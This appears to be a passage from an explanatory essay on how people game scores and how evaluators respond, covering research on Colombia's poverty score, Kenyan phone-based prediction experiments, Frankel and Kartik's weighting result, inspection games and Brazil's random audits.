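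The burden is often unequal. If each extra point takes one group twice as much effort or money, that group's burden is twice as large at every pass mark, and the gap between the groups grows as the pass mark rises. Even when points are equally hard to gain, a gap can arise if deserving members of one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. A lender that raises its threshold to guard against gaming would therefore demand more of creditworthy black applicants. The researchers took the difference in scores from data but assumed how hard scores are to raise, so their results don't show how much larger the burden on these applicants would be.

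In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) compared two groups, one of which can game the evaluation more easily, when the evaluator must apply the same rule to both. They proved that any sensible pass mark makes only one kind of error for each group, wrongly passing some members of the group that can game more easily and wrongly failing some members of the other. Their main example is the SAT, an American university admissions test, for which some families can afford coaching that raises scores without preparing the student any better for university. The same fee is also a larger sacrifice for a poorer family.

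In the example where half the charities can game, every bar from 0.5 to 0.7 was equally bad. Hu and colleagues showed that this exact tie requires, among other things, evenly spread quality and costs that rise in a straight line. If costs rise differently, one end of the range may be better than the other, but errors generally remain.

Hu and colleagues found that subsidising gaming for the group that finds it expensive can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the foundation minds failing a deserving charity slightly more than passing an undeserving one, so it sets the bar at 0.5 when only half can game. It then pays part of the cost of a consultant for the other half, so they can also add 0.2. The foundation can now avoid all mistakes by raising the bar to 0.7, and does so. Charities between 0.5 and 0.7 that used to pass without spending anything now have to pay to inflate their scores,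 and the gamers between 0.3 and 0.5 now fail. No charity gains, and the foundation is better off only if the extra accuracy is worth the cost of the subsidy.

### Colombia's poverty score

The models assume that agents know the rule. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula for a poverty score several years after the government began using it, so researchers could compare scores from before and after they learned it. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million urban residents, roughly 40 per cent of the population, whom municipalities interviewed between 1994 and 2003. The score ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and an urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality conducted its own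 interviews and entered the answers.

The formula added up points for about two dozen answers on education, housing, work, income and utilities. According to the weights that Camacho and Conover reproduce in an appendix, a cement floor was worth 3.6967 points and a dirt floor zero. So a family with a score of 49 would qualify if someone recorded its cement floor as dirt.

Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet. Without manipulation, roughly as many families should score just below 47 as just above it. From 1994 to 1997, Camacho and Conover's estimates of the drop from just below 47 to just above it were all between 0.02 and 0.08 (apparently in percentage points of the people interviewed), too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate rose to 0.87 in 1998 and 1.68 by 2001, and stayed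 above 1.5 until the data end in 2003.

Other traces in the data suggest tampering. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all of whom scored 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods but had the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, Camacho and Conover flagged around 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 91 per cent had been interviewed after 1997, and 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national household survey. When the researchers recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so whoever tampered with the records had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score.

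Camacho and Conover think local politicians were responsible for much of this, because a family that gets health insurance may vote for the politician who arranged it. In the early years, many people believed an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections of 1997. Once people understood the score mattered, politicians had more reason to change scores, and the published formula made this easier. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in the six months before an election. This comparison rests on just 132 observations, although it fits newspaper reports of politicians offering places in the scheme in exchange for votes.

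### Other explanations

Camacho and Conover considered several innocent causes of the drop at 47. To check whether the formula itself produces more scores just below 47 than just above it, they counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no break there. The drop appeared in 1998, before Colombia's severe recession of 1999, when national income fell by 4.2 per cent. They also applied the formula to household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, and found a smooth distribution.

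The researchers found no sign in the mix of municipalities or neighbourhoods that municipalities had interviewed their poorer districts later. That would in any case have shifted the whole distribution towards lower scores without creating a cliff at 47. Some families probably lied or hid their belongings, as anecdotes suggest, but families acting on their own would not explain 45,000 near-identical forms under the same supervisor.

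The evidence that people manipulated the scores is very strong. It is less certain that releasing the formula caused the manipulation, because no group of municipalities went without it. The public was learning about the threshold in the same period, and officials already had the program, so a patient official could presumably have found the weights by trial and error. Still, the drop appeared soon after the release and exactly at the threshold, and knowledge of the formula explains both better than the alternatives do.

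By Camacho and Conover's rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed, a number equal to a third of those who should have qualified according to the surveys. They put the cost at around 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have been in real need, in which case the manipulation corrected the formula's mistakes. But a family's chances probably also depended on where it lived and whom it knew, so the ability to game the formula was unequal on a large scale. If the government had responded by lowering the threshold to 40, families with a helpful official could still have qualified, while honest families scoring between 40 and 47 would have lost their insurance.

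The government instead introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. But Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found manipulation by individuals under the new system.

### Experiments on what people know

An experiment in Kenya had the comparison group that Colombia lacked. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gave 1,557 people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones and offered them up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly varied how much participants knew about the formula. Disclosing it reduced the performance of standard prediction models by 23 per cent on average, and that of a model designed to account for how hard phone behaviour is to manipulate by about 8 per cent. The random assignment makes this better evidence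 than Colombia's that knowing a formula matters. However, the researchers openly invited people to imitate someone else, and applicants for a real loan might be more cautious.

Gaming was much more limited in Indonesia. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with a government census of 25 million households that helped decide who would receive aid. In randomly chosen provinces, the census included extra questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. Six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions in a separate survey, but the effect then faded. Television sales did not change, so some people seem to have temporarily adjusted their answers rather than their purchases. These households also knew much less than a Colombian official with the full list of weights, who could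 see which answers to change and how much each change would lower the score.

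## Why giving a manipulable score less weight can improve decisions

A foundation that uses a pass mark can only raise or lower that mark. If it varies the size of each grant with the charity's score, it can also choose how much an extra point adds to the grant. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) showed that an evaluator facing manipulation should usually give an extra point less weight than the data seem to justify, and should commit to this in advance. The lower weight is meant to reduce the gaming itself, unlike shrinkage, which corrects for chance error.

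### How a score loses information

Frankel and Kartik describe each agent by two numbers. The first, η (eta), is its *natural level*, the score it would get if nothing depended on the score. This is what the evaluator wants to know. The second, γ (gamma), is its gaming ability. The evaluator sees neither number, only the agent's score *x*, and makes the decision

*y* = β*x* + β₀

The weight β is how much the decision changes for each extra point, and β₀ is a constant that applies to everyone. For the foundation, *y* could be the size of a grant, on a scale where each charity's ideal grant equals its natural level.

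Each extra point costs an agent more than the last. Raising the score from η to *x* costs (*x* − η)²/(2*m*γ) in total, where *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate for everybody. At that level, one more small step costs (*x* − η)/(*m*γ) per point and brings in β per point. The agent stops when the two are equal, which gives

*x* = η + *m*βγ

So the amount of gaming rises in proportion to the weight. For example, with *m* equal to 1, one charity might have a natural level of 1 and a gaming ability of 1, and another a natural level of 0 and a gaming ability of 2. If β is 1, both score 2 and the foundation can't tell them apart. If β is 0.5, they score 1.5 and 1, so the better charity ranks first.

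As with a pass mark, differences in gaming ability cause the problem. If natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated and have equal variance, natural level accounts for all of the variance in scores when the score's weight is 0, 80 per cent when it is 0.5 and 50 per cent when it is 1.

### Three ways to set the weight

The evaluator's loss is the square of the gap between its decision and the agent's natural level, averaged over all agents. Putting the agent's response into the decision rule gives the gap:

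*y* − η = β(η + *m*βγ) + β₀ − η = *m*βˆ2γ − (1 − β)η + β₀

The evaluator can choose β₀ so that the gap averages zero. This cancels the average amount of gaming, much as raising a pass mark does when everyone can game equally well. Only the variation between agents remains, and if η and γ are uncorrelated, the variances of the two terms add up:

Loss = (1 − β)²Var(η) + *m*²β⁴Var(γ)

The first term is the loss from treating good and bad charities too much alike, and it is zero when the weight is 1. The second is the loss from rewarding gaming. It rises quickly because a larger weight makes agents game more and also gives each gamed point more influence on the decision. Doubling the weight multiplies this term by 16.

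With *m* and both variances equal to 1, the loss is (1 − β)² + β⁴. If a foundation ignores the score and gives every charity the same grant, the weight β is 0 and the loss is 1.

A naive foundation studies scores from before any money depended on them. It finds that one extra point went with one extra unit of quality, so it sets the weight at 1. Once charities respond, its loss is 1, the same as if it had ignored the scores, even if it corrects for the average amount of gaming. If the score were four times as easy to manipulate, the naive rule's loss would be 16, far worse than ignoring the scores.

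A more careful foundation waits to find out how good some of the charities were, then re-estimates the weight from the new scores. The best-fitting weight is the covariance of *x* and η divided by the variance of *x*, which here is 1/(1 + β²). After a year at a weight of 1, the estimate is 0.5. Charities then game less, which raises the next estimate to 0.8. The one after that is 0.61, and the estimates settle at about 0.68. This is a *fixed point*, the weight that best fits the data generated when it is used. Its loss is 0.32.

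A foundation that can commit to a weight does better by choosing the one that gives the lowest loss, accounting for how charities will respond. Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives −2(1 − β) + 4β³ = 0, or 2β³ + β = 1. The solution is a weight of about 0.59, with a loss of 0.29.

Frankel and Kartik also divide the loss into *information loss* and *misallocation loss*. Information loss is the error that would remain if the evaluator used the scores it received as well as possible under a straight-line rule. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using them in some other way.

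| Rule | Weight | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Committed optimum | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

### Why the best weight is below the fixed point

At the fixed point, the foundation already makes the best use of its scores, so misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero, and a small change in the weight barely raises it. Information loss, however, falls steadily as the weight falls. Lowering the weight by 0.01 from the fixed point reduces information loss by about 0.0064 and raises misallocation loss by only about 0.0004. Economists call this a first-order gain against a second-order loss.

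Lowering the weight by 0.1 makes the gain about ten times as large but the harm about ninety times as large, and further cuts stop reducing the loss slightly before that point. This reasoning shows only that a small cut helps. There can be several fixed points, and the loss can have more than one low point, so Frankel and Kartik needed a longer proof to show that the single best weight lies below every positive fixed point.

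In this example, taking gaming into account at all matters more than commitment. Moving from the naive rule to the fixed point removes about two-thirds of the loss, and committing to the lower weight removes 9 per cent of what remains. When natural level and gaming ability are uncorrelated, both weights fall as manipulation gets easier, but the best weight is never less than about 79 per cent of the fixed point. If *m* is 4 instead of 1, the fixed point is 0.34, with a loss of 0.66, and the best weight is 0.28, with a loss of 0.62.

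### The temptation to raise the weight

A foundation that has announced a weight of 0.59 will wish it had chosen a higher one when the forms arrive. Charities have gamed less than they would have at the fixed point, so the scores are more reliable, and the best-fitting weight for them is 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would reduce this year's loss from 0.29 to 0.26, because the charities can no longer change their forms.

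But charities that expect the foundation to switch will game the score as much as is worthwhile at a weight of 0.74, and the loss at that weight is then 0.37. If the foundation keeps adjusting, it returns to the fixed point, where the loss is 0.32. It gains 0.03 in one year and loses about as much in every later year.

Commitment is harder still when many evaluators use the same score. A borrower who improves a credit score does so for all lenders at once, so no small lender can reduce gaming by lowering its own weight. If the others use a weight of 0.68 and one lender uses 0.59, that lender has the same information loss of 0.32 plus a misallocation loss of 0.01. If all the others used 0.59, its best weight would be 0.74. Each lender therefore wants to give the score more weight than is best for lenders as a group.

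For this reason, Frankel and Kartik think the fixed point predicts what a competitive market will do, whether the evaluators are banks using credit scores or colleges using admissions tests. They note that government intervention could improve accuracy, and that collusion between the evaluators could too. But their calculation covers only accuracy, and lenders that can agree on how to use a credit score might also agree on what interest to charge.

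### Leaving the weights to a scoring agency

An intermediary can provide some of the missing commitment. Frankel and Kartik describe a model from Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* in which an intermediary combines several measures into a single score. The intermediary shares the decision-maker's aims and can commit to a formula, but it can't control how the decision-maker uses the score.

Giving a score less weight would achieve nothing if it were the only measure. If an agency multiplied every score by 0.59, a lender could work out the original scores and use whatever weight it liked. With two or more measures, a lender that sees only the total can't work out the individual scores.

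Suppose a lender sees two measures. Borrowers can game the first, as in the earlier example. Nobody can game the second, but it contains random error with a variance of 1. If the lender can't commit to its weights in advance, they settle at 0.59 on the first measure and 0.21 on the second, and its loss is 0.205. If it can commit, it chooses weights of 0.50 and 0.25, and its loss falls to 0.188.

Now an agency collects both measures and publishes only a total, with weights of about 0.52 and 0.28. The lender does best to take this total at face value. The lender's loss is then 0.193, which secures about 70 per cent of the benefit of full commitment. If the lender could see the separate measures, it would want to raise the weight on the first to about 0.65, because borrowers have gamed it less. The arrangement would therefore fail if the lender could buy the first measure elsewhere or ask borrowers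 for it.

### When a lower weight does not help

Frankel and Kartik's result holds only when manipulation destroys information, which it does not always do. In the standard economic model of signalling, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973, better agents can raise their scores more easily. Each level of quality can then lead to a different score, which lets the evaluator infer an agent's quality exactly. Economists call this outcome *full separation*. Agents may still put a lot of effort into raising their scores, but the fixed point is already perfectly accurate, so lowering the weight can't make it more accurate. The fixed point is also perfectly accurate if everyone has the same gaming ability.

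The result can also reverse if the evaluator values gaming ability itself. A university may care how well applicants can prepare for a test, because they will have to prepare for other tests. A higher weight can make the score more informative about this ability and less informative about what applicants already knew. A university that cares enough about the ability to prepare should choose a weight above the fixed point.

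In the 2020 slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik add that the best weight on a score is higher if the effort to raise that score is productive, as when a charity hires trained teachers, and lower if the evaluator also wants to spare agents the burden of gaming. They also note that a nonlinear rule can usually do better than the best linear one, although a simple rule is easier to commit to because others can check whether the evaluator follows it.

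If good agents tend to be poor gamers, the best weight may be higher than the naive one, as could happen on a shopping site where the sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on their products. The best weight is still below the fixed point, and commitment can be much more valuable than in the uncorrelated example. In an extreme case with an almost perfect negative correlation, Frankel and Kartik found that the fixed point was barely better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule was almost perfectly accurate.

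### Measuring the cost of gaming in Kenya

To choose the weights, an evaluator has to know how much each measure would change if it were rewarded. The phone experiment in Kenya measured this directly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe the experiment in their 2020 paper and again in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), which is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*.

The researchers modelled their app on those of Kenyan lenders that grant small loans according to how applicants use their phones. People were already gaming these lenders' formulas. One fraudster spent several months working out a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to characteristics the app predicted, such as income or intelligence.

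In some weeks, participants were paid the same however they used their phones, which revealed their natural behaviour. In others, the researchers offered a reward for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Comparing the two kinds of week showed how much a given reward changed each behaviour, and so how hard that behaviour was to change.

Text messages were the easiest behaviour to change, and outgoing messages and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th. Many of the estimates for single behaviours were imprecise, but in general people differed most on the behaviours that were easiest to change. In Frankel and Kartik's model, these behaviours would lose the most information.

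The researchers then compared two kinds of formula. The standard kind came from LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps the most predictive behaviours and drops the rest, and assumes that nobody will change what they do. The other kind, which they call *strategy-robust*, used the measured costs to anticipate how people would respond. Each formula used at most three behaviours, so that participants could read it on a small screen. The formulas for predicting a high income had these weights, in US cents per action (a cent was then worth about one shilling):

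| Behaviour | Estimated cost of changing it | Standard weight | Strategy-robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

In the researchers' model, the expected change in a behaviour is its weight in the formula divided by a measure of how hard that behaviour is to change. Under the standard formula, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one extra call. The strategy-robust formula cut the weight on texts sent by 73 per cent, but the weight on calls by only 13 per cent. It also added evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change than texts in general.

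### What happened when people saw the formula

In the last stage, all participants learned what the app was designed to predict and how much they could earn. Only some, chosen at random, also saw the formula and got a calculator that showed how each behaviour would affect their payment.

People who did not see the formula were poor at guessing it. Their average behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in only 39 per cent of the comparisons, against 75 per cent when people could see it.

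The researchers measured accuracy by how far each payment was from what the person should have received, given their true characteristics. When participants could not see the formulas, the typical error across all characteristics was $3.78 for the standard formulas and $3.71 for the strategy-robust ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants could see the formulas, the errors were $4.64 and $4.13, making the strategy-robust formulas 11 per cent more accurate. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

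As in the 2020 version, disclosing the standard formulas increased their error by 23 per cent. When the evaluator also switched to the strategy-robust formula, error rose by 9.3 per cent, slightly more than the earlier estimate.

These results probably overstate the benefit for a typical prediction. In their August 2026 online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they chose which characteristics to predict partly because the two methods produced clearly different formulas for them. This criterion was not in their preregistered plan, and they acknowledge that it tends to favour predictions that are sensitive to manipulation. For income alone, the strategy-robust formula was only 5 per cent more accurate when the formulas were disclosed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Phone use also accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in income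 or intelligence to begin with.

The experiment is still good evidence in favour of anticipating gaming, because the researchers assigned the formulas at random and people gamed them for real money. It also supports Frankel and Kartik's explanation. When Björkegren and colleagues left unexplained differences in gaming ability out of their model, the model predicted the errors under disclosure no better than assuming that nobody would change their behaviour.

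The experiment compared the strategy-robust formulas with naive ones, not with a fixed point, so it did not directly test the value of commitment. The researchers could only use the Kenyan data to simulate an evaluator who kept re-estimating a standard formula. In the simulation, the re-estimated formulas came close to the strategy-robust ones after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, they ended up less accurate than the original formula.

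In an artificial example that the researchers designed to make manipulation very harmful, re-estimation never settled. The formula alternated between a high and a low weight on the behaviour that was easiest to game. Each new version had a squared error below 2 on the latest data, but the error exceeded 1,000 once people responded. The strategy-robust formula had an error of about 7 before and after they responded. An evaluator who checks a formula only against past data could therefore keep believing that the latest version had solved the problem.

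Dropping every behaviour that people can easily change is simpler, but it discards useful information. In the researchers' simulations, this made some formulas less accurate than giving those behaviours a smaller weight. Evaluators who can't run an experiment could ask people how they expect others to respond to a reward. When the researchers asked 171 people, including some experts, the answers were only loosely related to the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour (a correlation of 0.30). In simulations, formulas that used these guesses still predicted income much more accurately than the standard formula, and predicted intelligence about as accurately.

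## Random inspection and when it deters

Giving a score less weight makes gaming less rewarding, but it also makes less use of honest scores. An evaluator that can check what lies behind a score can also make gaming risky. The foundation could visit a charity's classroom and count the children. It can't visit every charity every day, so it has to decide how to spread its visits and how much to tell the charities about them.

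### What randomising guarantees

In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show their coins at the same time. Even wins Odd's penny if the coins match, and Odd wins Even's if they differ. If Even always plays heads, Odd will notice, play tails and win every round. Odd can also exploit a mere preference. If Even plays heads 60 per cent of the time, Odd can win an average of 0.2 pennies a round by always playing tails.

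If Even tosses the penny instead, the coins match half the time whatever Odd does, so neither player gains on average. Even can announce this method in advance, because knowing that heads has a 50 per cent chance doesn't help Odd.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem*, which extends this result to every game in which two players have a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player can randomise in a way that guarantees a certain average payoff, even if the opponent knows the probabilities, and the opponent can randomise in a way that stops the player from averaging more. In matching pennies this payoff is zero. The guarantee covers only the average, and it fails if the opponent can foresee the toss itself.

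### How often to inspect

The foundation and a charity are not exactly opposed in this way, because the foundation would rather have an honest charity than catch a dishonest one, and the charity would rather be honest than get caught. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is meeting legal obligations that they have an incentive to violate (von Stengel, 2014). Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

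Suppose a charity gains *g* on any day when it invents pupils for its attendance register and nobody notices. If a visitor catches it, it gains nothing and loses *F*. When the probability of a visit is *p*, inventing pupils does not pay if

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* ≤ 0

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*)

If *g* is 10 and *F* is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the charity would break even by cheating, and in these examples we assume it stays honest.

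A foundation that visits every fifth day pays for as many visits, on average, as one that visits with a probability of 0.2 each day. But once the charity learns the fixed schedule, it can gain 40 by inventing pupils on the other four days. Under the random schedule, it gains nothing on average by cheating on any day.

How the foundation draws inspection days also matters. Suppose it picks one day at random in each five-day week. If it picks Monday, the charity knows by Monday evening that the next four days are free, and if it picks Friday, there are none. The charity gets an average of two free days a week, compared with four if it knew the inspection day in advance. A separate draw every morning keeps the probability of a visit at 0.2 each day, but the workload becomes uneven. About a third of weeks would have no visit, and about a quarter would have two or more.

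A research brief from the Cato Institute (2022), an American think tank, reports the same general conclusion from the economic literature on audits, that random audits beat deterministic ones when monitoring is costly and agents can hide what they do. The brief also warns against judging enforcement before agents have had time to adapt. A visit every Friday might work well for a few weeks, until the charities noticed the pattern.

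A larger penalty can replace some of the visits. If *F* rises from 40 to 90, one visit in ten is enough. But the charity must expect to pay the penalty. Suppose that only a share *s* of visits to a cheating charity end in punishment, because the visitor misses the evidence or nobody acts on it. The condition becomes

*p* ≥ *g*/(*s*(*g* + *F*))

With the original penalty and *s* at 0.5, the foundation needs to visit with probability 0.4 to deter the charity. If *s* is below 0.2, even daily visits will not deter the charity.

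Regular visits may still suit an evaluator that mainly wants information. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator whose costly inspections reveal a firm's quality and give the firm an incentive to maintain it. For learning alone, random timing is inefficient because it sometimes puts two visits on consecutive days, when the second adds little, and sometimes leaves a long gap, during which the regulator's information becomes outdated.

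### When it is better to announce inspections

Now suppose the penalty *F* is only 10, so the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5. The foundation has 100 sites and can make 20 visits a day. If it spreads them evenly, each site has a 0.2 probability of being visited. A charity that cheats still gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, so every charity cheats despite the visits.

The foundation could instead announce that it will visit each of 40 sites with a probability of 0.5 and never visit the other 60. This also takes 20 visits a day, and it deters all 40. The other 60 cheat, as they would have done anyway. Visiting 20 sites with certainty would deter only those 20, so the best plan is to raise the probability of a visit to the threshold, and no higher, at as many sites as possible.

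The foundation has to announce the list, because if it chose the 40 sites by lot and kept them secret, each site would still estimate its risk at 0.2 and cheat. The timing of inspections within the announced group is still random, so none of the 40 sites knows whether it will be inspected on a given day.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding enforcement to analyse exams. He concluded that incentives should be concentrated on people for whom acting takes a lot of effort, so teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires. For example, suppose a course has ten topics, the test covers two, and knowing a tested topic is worth 10 units of effort to a student. If the teacher doesn't say which two, each topic is worth 2 units on average. A student who needs 1 unit of effort to learn a topic will learn all ten, while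 a student who needs 4 will learn none. If the teacher names the two topics, both students will learn only those two. Naming them increases total learning only if students who need 4 units outnumber those who need 1 by more than four to one. An employer who randomly draws the weights in a bonus formula relies on the same uncertainty as a teacher who doesn't name the topics.

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, worked out the general rule for police who want to minimise crime. Their opening example has 100 citizens, half of whom would never commit a crime. The other half will commit one unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check people at random, everyone has a 50 per cent chance of being checked, so half the population commits a crime. Suppose instead that half of each kind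 have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else. The brown-eyed citizens all obey the law, and the share of the population committing a crime falls to a quarter.

Whether the police should concentrate checks in this way depends on how the crime rate responds to the probability of a check. If each increase in that probability deters fewer people than the last, the police should check everyone with the same probability. If, over some range, each increase deters more people than the last, dividing the population into two groups and checking one group more often than the other can help. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that the police never need more than two groups.

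Suppose half of the foundation's sites have a threshold of 0.2 and the other half 0.5, and the foundation can't tell which is which. Spreading 20 visits over all 100 sites now deters the 50 with the lower threshold, while concentrating them on 40 sites still deters only 40, so the foundation should spread its visits.

The argument for concentrating also assumes that people can't move to the group the police are ignoring. Citizens can't change their eye colour, but a charity with several classrooms could invent pupils at one the foundation had promised not to visit. The argument also requires the police to keep their promise to check people even after the announcement has stopped those people from committing crimes.

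### Announced speed checks in Belgium

Belgian police did something similar on the motorways of East Flanders. They announced through newspapers, radio and the internet that they would check speeds on a given section during a given six-hour period. They did not reveal the direction of traffic or the exact place and time, and they usually hid the radar. It typically ran for three of the six hours and covered one of the two directions, so a driver on an announced section had about a 25 per cent chance of passing a working radar. Eeckhout and colleagues put the chance at 1 or 2 per cent on one of the main motorways when the police had made no announcement. The police fixed their schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it fairly mechanically.

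Between 2000 and 2002, the authorities more than doubled their limit on how many tickets the police could issue. According to the theory, police with more resources should announce more checks but leave their intensity unchanged. The share of road sections and periods with an announced check rose from 1.2 to 6.2 per cent, while the chance of meeting a machine during an announced check stayed between 24 and 30 per cent on that motorway. The police were behaving roughly as the theory recommends.

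The effect on drivers is less clear. The researchers' counts of vehicles and tickets imply the following shares of passing vehicles that got a ticket:

| Year | Announced checks | Unannounced checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| 2001 | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| 2002 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 2003 (first half) | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The share of drivers speeding was lower during announced checks in the first three years, but higher in 2003. These shares aren't adjusted for differences between roads or times of day. Even so, the gaps are small for such a large difference in risk, perhaps because many drivers had not heard the announcements. Eeckhout and colleagues used their model and published estimates of the value of a life to conclude that spending slightly more on enforcement would have saved lives worth about as much as the extra spending.

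### Committing to a random schedule

A foundation that deters all cheating will find none on its visits, and may question whether they are worth paying for. Suppose again that *g* is 10 and *F* is 40, that a visit costs the foundation 1, and that an undetected false register costs it 10. If every charity is honest, the foundation saves money by not visiting. But if it stops visiting, charities will cheat, and visits become worthwhile again.

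If the foundation cannot commit to a rate of visits, it and the charities settle where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. One charity in ten cheats, so a visit prevents an average loss of 1, which equals its cost. The foundation visits with a probability of 0.2, so a charity gains nothing on average by cheating. The foundation's average loss is then 1 per charity per day. If it can commit to the same probability of visiting, no charity cheats, and it loses only the 0.2 it spends on visits.

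*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes an inspector who acts as a leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it, and shows that this idea applies naturally to inspections. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reports that, under reasonable assumptions, such leadership implies that the other side will comply with the rules. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player who announces the probabilities does exactly as well as one who keeps them private.

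Committing in advance has a drawback when an inspector can still repair the damage after a violation. Leshem and Tabbach, in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, compare an authority that commits first with one that waits to see how much offending there is and then adjusts its enforcement. A foundation would have less reason to commit in advance if it could recover all the money it paid for invented pupils.

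Suppose a security team with a sniffer dog can guard only one of two airport terminals at a time. An attack does no harm where the team is, but an attack on the unguarded terminal does 3 units of harm at terminal A and 1 at terminal B. If the team is always at A, an attacker who has watched it will choose B and do 1 unit of harm. If the team splits its time equally and at random, the attacker will choose A and do 1.5 units on average. If it spends three-quarters of its time at A, an attack on either terminal does 0.75 units on average, and by the minimax theorem no other split does better. A good random schedule therefore gives more time to the places where an attack would do more harm, but still guards every place some of the time.

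A real airport has too many possible schedules to work this out by hand. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* describes ARMOR, a program that has randomised road checkpoints and dog patrol routes at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007. ARMOR treats the problem as a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*. "Stackelberg" means that one side commits to its probabilities and the other observes them before acting, and "Bayesian" means that the police don't know which of several types of attacker they face.

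The police can adjust or override ARMOR's schedule to fit local constraints. This makes the program practical, but frequent changes could bring back the habits it was meant to remove, so it warns users when their changes seem to weaken the randomisation. The deployment shows that a police force can work to a random schedule. Showing that the schedule deters anyone is much harder, because attacks on a single airport are so rare that several years without one are likely under any schedule.

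### Brazil's audit lotteries

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their use of federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, report that the government had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by February 2015. For each audit, a team of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks examining accounts, inspecting building works and checking that public services existed.

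The average chance of an audit was 1.3 per cent in a single lottery. Over a mayor's four-year term, the chance ranged from 8.6 per cent in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4 per cent in Rio de Janeiro. By the formula for the inspection threshold, only an expected loss of more than ten times the gain from corruption would deter a mayor in Minas Gerais, even if an audit always led to punishment. In Rio de Janeiro, a loss of about three times the gain would be enough.

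The lottery chose many municipalities more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare municipalities it had chosen before with those it had chosen for the first time. Auditors found about 8 per cent less corruption in the municipalities with a previous audit. Each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in places with local media.

Mayors had to guess their risk of being audited, because the government held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others. Avis and colleagues think that audits led mayors to raise their guesses, which would not have happened if they had known the exact odds. The effect on neighbours supports this explanation. A past audit also raised the chance of later legal action by 20 per cent. In the researchers' model, fear of legal costs accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption.

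Both groups faced the same risk of a future audit, so the 8 per cent does not measure the effect of the whole programme. The study also did not compare random audits with scheduled ones. Avis and colleagues mention research on Puerto Rico, where mayors could foresee their audits. Reports published just before an election reduced corruption there at first, but the effect had disappeared by later rounds. This is consistent with mayors behaving well only when an audit is due, although Puerto Rico and Brazil differ in many other ways.

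Zamboni and Litschig (2011), in *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, tested the effect of audit probability in an experiment designed with the federal audit agency. In May 2009 the agency drew 120 municipalities by lot, announced that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and wrote to their mayors. Their audit risk was therefore 25 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent a year for the other roughly 5,400 municipalities. The agency announced which group it would concentrate on but selected within it at random, so the 120 mayors knew that they were at high risk but not which of them would be audited.

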